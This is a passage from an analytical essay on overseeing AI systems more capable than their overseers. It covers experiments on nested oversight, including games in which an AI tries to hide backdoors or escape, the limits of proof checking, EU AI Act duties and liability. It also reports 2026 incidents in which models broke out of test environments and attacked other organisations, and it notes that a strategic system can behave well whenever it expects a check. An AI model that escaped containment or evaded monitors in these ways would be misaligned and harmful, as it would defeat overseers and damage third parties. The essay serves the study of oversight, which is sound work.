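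Some of that larger gain probably came from the chance to revise rather than from the comments. The researchers also let the strong model try each task 16 times and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Without comments, the model solved 77.8 per cent of the instruction tasks. When they reused bad comments, choosing where possible one that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, it still solved 88.0 per cent. Useful comments raised this only to 90.9 per cent. On the science questions, bad comments removed the benefit entirely.

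A weak supervisor can therefore sometimes improve a stronger model's work. But these tests measure whether the work improved, and an overseer who has to approve or reject a decision also needs to know whether the decision is good enough.

### Oversight in stages

In nested scalable oversight, as in recursive reward modelling, each system that has been checked helps to check a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often this would work.

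They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. Players with equal ratings each win half their games, and a player who is 400 points ahead wins about ten times for every loss. For an overseer rated *G* and an opponent rated *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games against each other. Each model received one rating for its skill as an overseer and another for its skill at defeating oversight. The researchers estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability, which they measured by the model's score on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

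From these trends, they calculated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player in a group who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
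| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's calculated success rate is barely above guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other three games, so their rates can't be compared directly with debate's. All four rates fall further as the gap grows, with debate levelling off at about 50 per cent.

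A simplified example shows why stages can help. Suppose a task favours the overseer as much as a 400-point lead would, so that the overseer is ten times as likely to win as an opponent of equal general ability. Checking a program for one known kind of flaw might be such a task. Suppose also that the target system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Stages | Gap at each stage | Overseer's lead after the 400-point advantage | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing all |
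|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 350 | 88% | 37% |

Two stages are better than one because each is much easier than a single stage would be. With eight stages, each is only slightly easier than with four, but there are twice as many chances to fail.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumptions that the overseer's advantage stays at 400 points however capable the systems become, that general ability turns into skill equally fast for the overseer and the system being overseen, and that the stages are equal in size and fail independently. Another assumption is that a system that passes its check is fully trustworthy as the next overseer.

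The overseer's starting advantage matters most. Without it, oversight across the 400-point gap would succeed 9 per cent of the time with one stage, 6 per cent with two and 2 per cent with four. Adding stages does not help when the task gives the overseer no advantage, and Engels and colleagues prove the same for their own model when skill rises equally fast on both sides.

In the debate experiments, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger attackers produced more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to detect.

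The 400-point results call for considerable caution. The 14 models date from early 2025 or before, and their general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377. A 400-point gap is wider than that entire 274-point range, and the calculation assumes that the trends continue in a straight line. The researchers measured only single stages and multiplied the results. The opponents were models told to act as adversaries, which may behave differently from a system with hostile aims of its own.

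It is especially doubtful that the stages are independent, since systems from the same developer may miss the same problems. Engels and colleagues leave open whether linked errors would add up or offset each other.

Even a high success rate may be too low if people have to repeat the process. A chain that works 90 per cent of the time has less than an even chance of working seven times in a row. For comparison, the US nuclear reactor standard that the researchers cite limits core damage to less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

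Developers seem to have put little of this research into practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, though companies may do so without publishing it. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

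### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the clearest case of a weaker party verifying a stronger one's work, because some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a host wants to seat 200 wedding guests at 20 tables so that none of 900 quarrelling pairs share a table. Finding such a plan could be beyond any human planner. If an AI system produces one, the host can check each of the 900 pairs without knowing how the system found the plan. Lechner and colleagues apply the same idea to logical formulas, where an AI system can prove that a solution exists by providing one.

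A proof assistant such as Lean extends this to mathematical arguments. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. The program could not have found the proof itself, but unlike the judges in the debate experiments, it is unaffected by confident language or length. Unless the checker has a bug, a model trained against it can earn a reward only by producing a valid proof of the statement it was given.

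AI companies already produce so much mathematics that such checking is necessary. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 unsolved problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. For the other roughly 400, readers have to follow the argument themselves or find another way to test it.

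A proof assistant rejects a proof step that depends on a wrong sign, but it cannot detect a wrong sign in the theorem's statement because it has no access to what the author meant. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim behind it.

The mismatch can be hard to see. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a withdrawal push an account below zero. An AI system writes and proves the theorem "balance minus withdrawal is at least zero", but it represents the amounts as natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up), and Lean defines 3 minus 5 in the natural numbers as 0. The theorem is therefore true for any two amounts, whether or not the software prevents overdrafts. Lean accepts the proof, and only a person who knows both the definition and the bank's purpose would notice the problem.

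So a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. This is far less work than checking the proof, since a statement may take up half a page when its proof takes up 300. The reader can also test the statement on simple cases, such as a withdrawal of €5 from an account with €3. In research mathematics, though, even the half page can require an expert.

The dam report shows a further limit. Lean would rightly accept a proof that, if the gates fail independently, a joint failure is as rare as the report says. But a proof doesn't establish its own assumptions, so somebody must still inspect the generator to check whether the gates do fail independently.

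Few legal or welfare decisions come in a form that a proof assistant could check, though part of a benefit claim might. If the rules exclude anyone with savings above €16,000, a program can verify that an agency applied the limit correctly to the figure on file. But the main question in a disability claim may be whether the claimant can reliably prepare a simple meal, which depends on what "reliably" means, how much weight a doctor's letter deserves and whether a good day last March was typical. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to statements with a definite truth value, and reasonable officials can disagree about whether "the claimant can reliably prepare a simple meal" is such a statement.

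Even where the rules are precise, a proof would show only that the refusal follows from the recorded facts, which the claimant often disputes. An agency could make better use of formal proof on the software itself, for example by proving that it never refuses a claim while a medical report is missing. If the report arrived but was misread, the claimant would still need someone to reread it.

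## Where the three notions conflict

Suppose the claimant whose medical report the system misread asks the benefits agency to have a person reread it. Her file is 600 pages long, so the case handler uses AI assistants. Lawyers and alignment researchers could object to what happens next for different reasons. Some of their disagreements would disappear if they defined their terms, and others if the agency had more staff and money. A few would remain because people want different things from a decision.

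### How much help leaves the judgement human

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. Scalable oversight puts AI systems between the human overseer and the evidence. For instance, the agency might hold a debate about the refusal, with one AI system defending it and another attacking it. The second system points to a letter on page 412, in which a consultant says that the claimant cannot stand for more than five minutes. The handler restores the benefit after reading only that page of the 600.

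A lawyer could object that the handler saw only what two machines had selected. If both had missed another letter on page 530, the handler would have decided without knowing it existed. Liability is also a reason to insist on people, regardless of their skill. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that liability works by making someone compensate the victim and by deterring misconduct, and that so far only humans can make amends or be deterred.

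An alignment researcher would reply that a handler with twenty minutes for the whole file has two seconds per page and will probably miss both letters. The Act doesn't rule out assistance either. Article 14 calls for "human-machine interface tools", which put software between the person and the evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring a human to be able to override the system, not to be present. A handler with an AI assistant can still override the system.

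Judges also rely on opposing lawyers to find the pages that matter. But the claimant's lawyer acts for her and answers to a professional body, while the AI challenger does neither. The comparison with a court is therefore much stronger if the claimant can add her own pages and arguments.

Baum and Laux distinguish between independent and machine-dependent judgements. A radiologist who examines a mammogram that an AI system has flagged could have reached the same view alone, while a surgeon who sees the boundaries of a tumour only through an augmented-reality display depends on the machine. The surgeon is surely still exercising judgement, so dependence on a machine doesn't by itself make a judgement the machine's. But oversight does require some independence from the particular system under scrutiny, so the handler can more safely rely on an assistant that is unlikely to share the benefits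 system's faults.

In the debate, the handler personally judged that the letter contradicts the refusal, but trusted that nothing else in the file mattered. The agency can test whether that trust is justified by having the assistants leave out a decisive document in 100 test files and counting how often handlers still reach the right decision. If handlers do so in only three files, the assistants are in effect deciding the other 97. This wouldn't necessarily be a reason to remove the assistants, since the handlers might do even worse without them, but the agency could hardly call the results human decisions.

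Much of this conflict is about words. The AI Act requires a person with authority and alignment research needs a reliable judgement, and an assisted handler can provide both. The phrase "human in the loop" obscures this because it has two senses. Wilson and colleagues point out that a person kept in the loop by a colleague only receives information, whereas an engineer's control loop changes what the machine does. An agency that copies a handler into every refusal email has a human in the loop only in the first sense.

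### One claimant or a million decisions

A system can do exactly what its developers and the agency intended and still wrong the claimant. If a clerk scanned her consultant's letter into someone else's file, the system would apply the right rule to the documents it had, and she would be left without an income. An alignment researcher would find nothing to correct in the model.

Perfect remedies for individuals can also leave a flawed system in place. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year, mostly with fluctuating conditions, and one in ten of them appeals. A tribunal that never makes a mistake gives 1,000 people their money. The other 9,000 go without, and the next year the system wrongly refuses another 10,000.

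Some harms aren't visible in any single decision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent repeatedly declines a student's requests for a meeting because something more urgent has come up. Someone checking the replies one at a time might approve them all, since each is defensible, but the student ends up without supervision.

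The case for putting the individual first is that other people's gains don't reduce one person's loss. If a better model reduces wrongful refusals from 5,000 to 1,000, each of those 1,000 people has as strong a claim to a remedy as before. The case for putting the system first is that one correction may help more people than years of appeals, including people who are too ill to appeal or don't know they can.

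These aims compete mainly for resources. If a hearing costs €500 and a thorough audit costs €500,000, the audit uses the money for 1,000 hearings. An agency with a large enough budget would pay for both.

The agency can also link them fairly cheaply. The tribunal could send every refusal it overturns to an auditor, who would look for similar cases, and the agency could reopen those without waiting for appeals. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) accepts that effective redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations, so a disability charity might raise a pattern that no single claimant could see. But developers should be careful about retraining the system on successful appeals alone, because people who appeal are probably more likely to have a lawyer or a well-documented condition. The system might improve for them while continuing to fail everyone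 else.

### A correct decision or a human one

More money would not settle whether a human should still decide when a machine decides better. Suppose human judges wrongly turn down 8 in every 100 eligible claimants and an AI system wrongly turns down 3. The right to a human judge that Satterthwaite defends would still apply, even though keeping human judges would wrongly deny benefits to 500 more of every 10,000 eligible claimants.

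The claimant might reasonably say that she came for the money, not for a hearing. A state that knows of a more accurate method and declines to use it accepts those 500 losses, which fall on people who are disabled and often poor. Anyone who defends the human judge has to justify those losses.

Corrêa and colleagues identify three aims of human oversight: correcting errors and bias, making a person accountable, and bringing empathy into decisions. Only the first is mainly about accuracy. They illustrate empathy with a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or siblings to look after. The teacher can then extend deadlines or change the form of assessment, which a rigid rule about marks would not allow. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly secures these aims, and suggest that societies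 may choose to keep humans involved even if machines become able to do all the overseeing.

The argument from empathy is weaker than it looks if the claim is that empathy leads to better results. The teacher decided well because of a fact that came out in conversation, and an AI interviewer might have discovered it too. People also tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, which is a poor basis for allocating benefits. The argument is stronger if the claimant wants, whatever the outcome, to be heard by someone who can understand what a refusal would mean for her. Evidence about error rates cannot refute that preference, because it is about values.

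Letting people choose between an AI decision tomorrow and a human judge later is at best a partial solution, because someone with no income doesn't have much of a choice if the wait for a judge is two years.

A better compromise is to let the AI system grant claims but have a human judge decide every claim the system would refuse. An eligible claimant would then lose only if the system and the judge both got her case wrong. If their errors were independent, about 24 of the 10,000 eligible claimants would lose (3 per cent of 8 per cent). Even if the judge always agreed with the system, 300 would lose, compared with 800 under human judges alone.

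The compromise would lead to more payments to people who don't qualify, since they would need to convince only the system or the judge, not both. The agency would probably also need a law authorising the automatic grants, because they are decisions with legal effects under the GDPR. The compromise fails when two people want the same thing, as when two parents each seek custody of a child, because a decision for one is a decision against the other. In such cases a legislature may have to choose between accuracy and a human judge.

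### A sound answer without reasons

Now suppose the AI challenger finds nothing decisive in the claimant's file and the handler upholds the refusal. The agency has some evidence that the refusal is sound, but it still has to write to the claimant. If it tells her only that its second system could not find a mistake, she has nothing to argue against. A machine-checked proof thousands of steps long would hardly help her more, and a model trained by weak-to-strong methods may produce no argument at all.

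People sensibly rely on results that nobody has explained to them. Patients, for example, accept blood tests because the tests have a good record. If a method has been right in 999 of 1,000 verified cases, that record may be better evidence that a decision is correct than a plausible explanation that software wrote afterwards. A law that requires a simple reason for every decision may encourage agencies to give misleading reasons.

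But the claimant, unlike most patients, often knows something her assessors don't. If the reason given in the letter is that she walked 200 metres unaided on 3 March, she can reply that she was in a hospital bed that day. Without reasons, she wouldn't know that her hospital stay mattered. Giving reasons helps make the decision accurate, as well as showing her respect.

Baum and colleagues argue that a person can have a right to an answer even when no technical explanation is available. The neglected student can still demand an answer from the head of the research group if nobody can reconstruct which factors led to the agent's decisions. The head might justify the pattern, excuse it, show that the agent didn't cause the harm, argue that preventing it wasn't part of her role, or apologise. The benefits agency could similarly explain why it chose its system and how it tested the system. It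 owes the claimant at least that, but this wouldn't explain the refusal. It would also fall short of what CK won in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which was an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result.

Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, propose treating oversight as contestation rather than supervision, and have made an art installation where the public can practise challenging AI systems. They argue that human oversight is technically impossible because these systems work with numerical representations that people can't read. That goes too far, because a radiologist can check a marked area on a scan without seeing inside the model. But the emphasis on contestation suits the claimant, who also doesn't need to see inside the model to prove that she was in hospital.

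Debate could serve the claimant better than a bare score, because it produces a transcript in ordinary language. The agency could send her the transcript and let her add an argument before the handler decides. It could also make it a rule to refuse claims only on grounds it can state to the claimant, and to use unexplained warnings only as a reason to investigate.

Under that rule, the agency would keep paying people who were about to get well, even when a system had correctly detected signs of recovery that no doctor could see. Better methods of explanation would make such cases rarer. In the remaining cases, whether a state may act against someone on grounds that it cannot tell them would be a question about values.

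### Blame for what nobody could have checked

Suppose the refusal was wrong, a newspaper reports it, and the minister blames the handler who approved it. The handler had one minute for the file and could see only a score.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator becomes a moral crumple zone by taking the blame, despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

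One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the designers had left them without the reading they needed, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

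In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver.

Crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months studying the causes. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence comes from a handful of cases and concerns public perceptions, mostly in America, rather than legal liability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI and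 argues that putting a human in the loop shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim later harms.

There is still a case for holding overseers responsible, because people who will never have to answer for a decision have less reason to check it. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot be. But the strength of this case depends on how much choice the overseer had.

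In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how overseers feel when software narrows their choices. In their experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Some participants could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one. It never removed the correct action in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash.

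Participants who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The group with one option was also the only group that made better decisions, so the software improved safety only when it left people nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

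The results are less clear about who else the participants held responsible. According to the abstract, their ratings of the AI system did not differ between groups, but in the results section those ratings differ significantly between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ.

A feeling of responsibility is also poor evidence of control. Participants with several options may have felt responsible for the last flight's crash, which nothing could have prevented, though some may have been thinking of earlier ones. An employer could exploit this by adding a useless second option, a pseudo-choice of the kind Faas and colleagues warn against. The participants were not experts and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might react differently.

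Other people may also blame the human more when the partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Each described a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without making clear which member was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers did not preregister the studies.

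The drone and lending results both fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems to have had a choice, though the results may look contradictory. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI system as less free to choose than a human colleague. A handler with an override button looks free to choose, even if they had very little time to use it.

One solution is to separate having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. Baum and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability", under which the person who sets the terms on which an AI agent acts must account for harms that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. On this view, they deserve blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues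 reply that the person had that opportunity earlier, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm.

In the benefits case, this reasoning suggests that the agency, rather than the handler, should answer for the error. The agency's managers chose the system and decided how many files each handler would get. The handler had little chance to take precautions and almost none to notice the error. If the system did not follow reasonable limits that the agency had set, the provider must answer too. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for one party means less for the others, so the agency and the provider can each be fully answerable.

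Who must pay remains an open question. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, will help some victims. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, courts may presume that a product was defective and caused the harm, for example when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive mainly covers injury and damage to property, so a lost benefit payment alone would not be covered.

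Few people would defend punishing a handler for an error the handler could not have seen, so this conflict is mostly about resources and authority. Giving handlers more time, a better screen and real power to reverse decisions would remove much of it.

### Where the notions support each other

Lawyers, human rights bodies and alignment researchers all have reasons to want a system that people can stop. If the benefits system starts refusing everyone from one town, halting it protects the people whose claims come next and gives engineers time to find the fault. The agency has to decide beforehand what the halt will switch off. Freezing every payment could do more harm than the faulty refusals, so existing payments should continue while the system is off. Stopping an AI agent can be harder, because it may already have sent letters or changed records. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that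 Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice.

Constraints that the system cannot override also serve all three aims. Both the AI Act's preamble and paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report mention them. Baum and colleagues propose that the people responsible for an agent write down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and when it must hand over to a person. The benefits system, for example, might be allowed to request medical records but not to change bank details, and it might have to hand over any claim in which the claimant disputes a fact. The claimant would then get a person when she needed one, and handlers would have fewer files to read. As with any anticipatory correction, the people in charge would inspect the results and revise the rules.

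Baum and colleagues admit that such documents and inspections can end up being only for show. They would postpone the use of a high-risk agent, rather than lower the standard, if developers cannot yet build one that people can oversee in this way.

Records are useful to everyone only if they contain enough detail. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy the letter of a recording duty and still fail to support oversight. An entry such as "claim 48213, refused, 14:02" shows that a claim was refused and when, but a tribunal also needs to know which documents the system used, which rule it applied and whether a handler could have stepped in. An auditor could use the same information to find other people affected by an error, and an engineer could use it to check whether a new version still makes that error. But somebody has to be able to read the records,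 and nobody could read a million justifications.

Independent auditors can test the other safeguards. According to the Council of Europe, testing under its Framework Convention may include giving independent auditors access to aspects of an AI system. At the benefits agency, an auditor could plant errors to see whether handlers catch them, and press the stop button on an ordinary working day to check that existing payments continue. But to estimate how many refusals are wrong, the auditor needs people or records that show what the right decisions would have been.

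## Whether a legal mandate could secure oversight of a superhuman system

If a system predicts recovery better than any doctor, nobody can tell an auditor which claims it wrongly refused until it is clear which claimants recovered. A legislature could still order companies to oversee the system effectively. The order's effect would depend on whether it demands the reliable judgement that alignment researchers want, whether it allows their methods, whether anyone could tell if a company had complied, and whether it would lead anyone to develop a method that works.

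The answers depend on the way in which the system is superhuman. Under the AI Act they are roughly these:

| | Speed or volume | Expertise | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a reliable judgement? | Yes, in high-risk uses | Arguably, in high-risk uses | Only in part |
| Does it permit the methods? | Yes | Yes, though setting limits in advance achieves less | Yes, with the same weakness |
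| Could anyone verify compliance? | Yes, at a cost | Where outcomes emerge later or checking is cheap | Not reliably by testing behaviour |
| Could a mandate bring oversight about? | Largely, through staff and waiting periods | It could block use until a method works | It could block use, but proof would be harder |

### What "effectively overseen" can mean

Alignment researchers consider oversight successful if its verdicts match those a fully informed overseer would reach, and still match after developers have used them to train the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not state this condition, so a court would have to infer it from the words "effectively overseen".

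Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk system that recommends drug doses by a method no pharmacologist can follow. Its main remaining danger is an occasional lethal dose that looks ordinary. A doctor who understands the interface, may override any dose and has a stop button would still let the lethal doses through. Article 14 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, and this oversight barely reduces the largest one. EU courts usually interpret a law in light of its purpose, so they could well conclude that the system is not effectively overseen.

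The hospital's supplier would have good replies. None of the article's five abilities is judging whether a particular output is right. The Act deals with accuracy in a separate article, so the supplier could argue that dosing errors belong there. Overseers need the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article also concerns the period when the system is in use, whereas much of the alignment condition concerns training.

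A court could plausibly take a middle position and require some workable way of catching dangerous errors, such as a second system that checks each dose against the patient's records. The court is much less likely to interpret Article 14 as covering how the system was trained. A system that its supplier trained to win doctors' approval might have learned to recommend doses that look right, and Article 14 would not directly address that.

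On the stricter reading, a supplier that cannot offer a workable way to catch the errors is barred from selling the system for that use. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that a high-risk AI agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. The duties have not yet taken effect, so no court has ruled on this.

The dispute matters little for systems that exceed people only in speed or volume, because a person with enough time could judge any one of their outputs. It matters more for systems that can adjust their behavior strategically. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, but a system that behaves well whenever it predicts a check produces no anomalies for them to detect.

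### Models outside Article 14

The most capable systems may never come under Article 14, because it covers only high-risk uses. Designing computer chips, or writing software for the company that built the system, is usually not a high-risk use.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A model is in the strictest class, "with systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks. A Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter names four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber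 attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

These rules are closer to alignment research than Article 14 is, since they apply to the model itself and treat loss of control as a danger. But they focus on the level of risk rather than on having a person who can judge what the model does. The provider also makes the first assessment, and if it cannot tell whether a model is hiding something, it may rate the risk as acceptable in good faith.

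The law can also split responsibility between firms. If one firm builds a benefits agent on another firm's model, the agent's provider has the human oversight duties under Article 14 and the model's provider has the duties on systemic risk. The agent's provider must make oversight possible without having seen how the model was trained.

### The dispute over internal testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar case at Google, where a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. All these incidents happened in testing, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates products.

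The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

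The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is on the market or in service. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) quotes the Commission's own statement that the law does not apply to testing before a system "is marketed or put into operation". But in September 2026 the Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

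Both statements could be true if the duties start to apply once a company markets a model and then cover the model's whole history. That reading would exclude a model the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no agreement yet on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines the case for a wider reach. It turns on the difference between testing a model and using it:

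1. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which can include making it available to its own staff in the EU.
2. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. But recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
3. A company that gives its engineers an internal coding agent has therefore brought both the agent and the underlying model under the Act.
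4. Article 2(6) exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes this from research aimed at products. A model that helps to build the company's next commercial model would not qualify.

This chain has weak points. Recitals are not binding, and recital 97 itself excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An American company could also keep the model, its users and its results outside the EU.

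Pistillo's argument is persuasive for a model that staff in the EU use in their daily work, but much less so for one that is only being tested. Its strength could therefore depend heavily on the facts of each incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, so a regulator would want to know what else OpenAI was using that model for.

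EU chemicals law may help interpret the AI Act. It defines scientific research partly by its controlled conditions, which Pistillo suggests as a starting point. Conditions were not controlled once a model had entered another company's servers. The chemicals law also limits scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance a year, but Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still counts as scientific research.

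A law that takes effect only when a model is released would miss a period in which oversight of a superhuman system may be most needed. Companies have their strongest models before anyone else does, and they use such models to develop the next ones. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

### Setting limits before an agent acts

The AI Act does not stop an overseer from using AI assistants, or a developer from training a model by debate. It is less clear whether the Act allows oversight in which nobody watches the system act. An AI agent may take dozens of small actions an hour. The agent saves little work if a person has to approve each one, but serious harm can build up unnoticed if the person reads only monthly totals.

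Baum and colleagues propose a scheme of written rules, later inspection and revision. They argue that it lets a person oversee such an agent mainly before and after it acts, and still satisfy Article 14.

They match this arrangement to the abilities in Article 14(4). Records that can be checked against the rules let the overseer monitor the agent and notice anomalies, as point (a) requires. Rules that state their reasons help the overseer interpret what the agent did, under point (c). The power to revise the rules and automatic triggers that halt the agent or hand a case to a person serve points (d) and (e). The mapping omits point (b), awareness of automation bias, although someone who reads an agent's own account of its conduct could easily trust it too much.

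The arrangement resembles ordinary delegation, in which a manager sets goals and later assesses results, except that a manager can ask a new employee whether they understand why a rule matters and correct any misunderstanding. Baum and colleagues doubt that a conversation reliably changes what an AI agent will do, so they want the reasons written into the rules. Without those reasons, an agent can get every small step right and still miss the purpose of the task. For example, a self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly but hurry when its owner mainly wanted to arrive safely.

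The process can fail in four places. In the benefits agency, managers might forget to write a rule for claimants who are in hospital. The software might turn "allow a fair time to send evidence" into a fixed seven-day deadline. The agent might not apply the deadline, or nobody might read the records. Baum and colleagues would hold the agency responsible for the missing rule and the unread records, and the provider responsible for the software error and the agent's failure to apply the deadline.

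They also list limits of their own account. Reading records and revising rules takes regular attention, and an overseer without enough time will fail however good the design is. It is also partly luck whether the rules cover the difficult cases. The account covers one person in charge of one or more agents. It does not yet extend to agents that negotiate with each other, or to deployments where an institution, such as a benefits agency, is in charge.

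Even if the argument about Article 14 is right, the GDPR could still prohibit this arrangement. An agent that refuses claims within limits managers set in advance decides each claim without human involvement, so the agency would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

Like other forms of anticipatory correction, the scheme works better for agents that are merely fast than for agents that know more than their overseers. A strategic agent helps produce the records and may not stop and ask when it should. Limits that other software enforces, such as denying the agent access to the payment system, are more robust because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

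### Checklists and experiments

A regulator has to decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes.

One way to check compliance is with a checklist. An inspector confirms that the overseer has been told about automation bias, trained on the system's limitations and given a stop button. This is cheap and predictable, but a company can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. The list also can't be complete, since it could be extended to cover the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and much else.

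The other extreme is to measure how overseers perform. Researchers record whether they notice and correct faulty outputs while working with the system for a set time. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of errors the staff at a benefits agency catch, to within about six percentage points. If the true share is about 90 per cent, the regulator needs to plant around 100 errors. It puts an error in only one of every twenty files, so that staff don't expect one in every file, which makes 2,000 files. At twenty minutes a file, the test takes one person about 89 working days.

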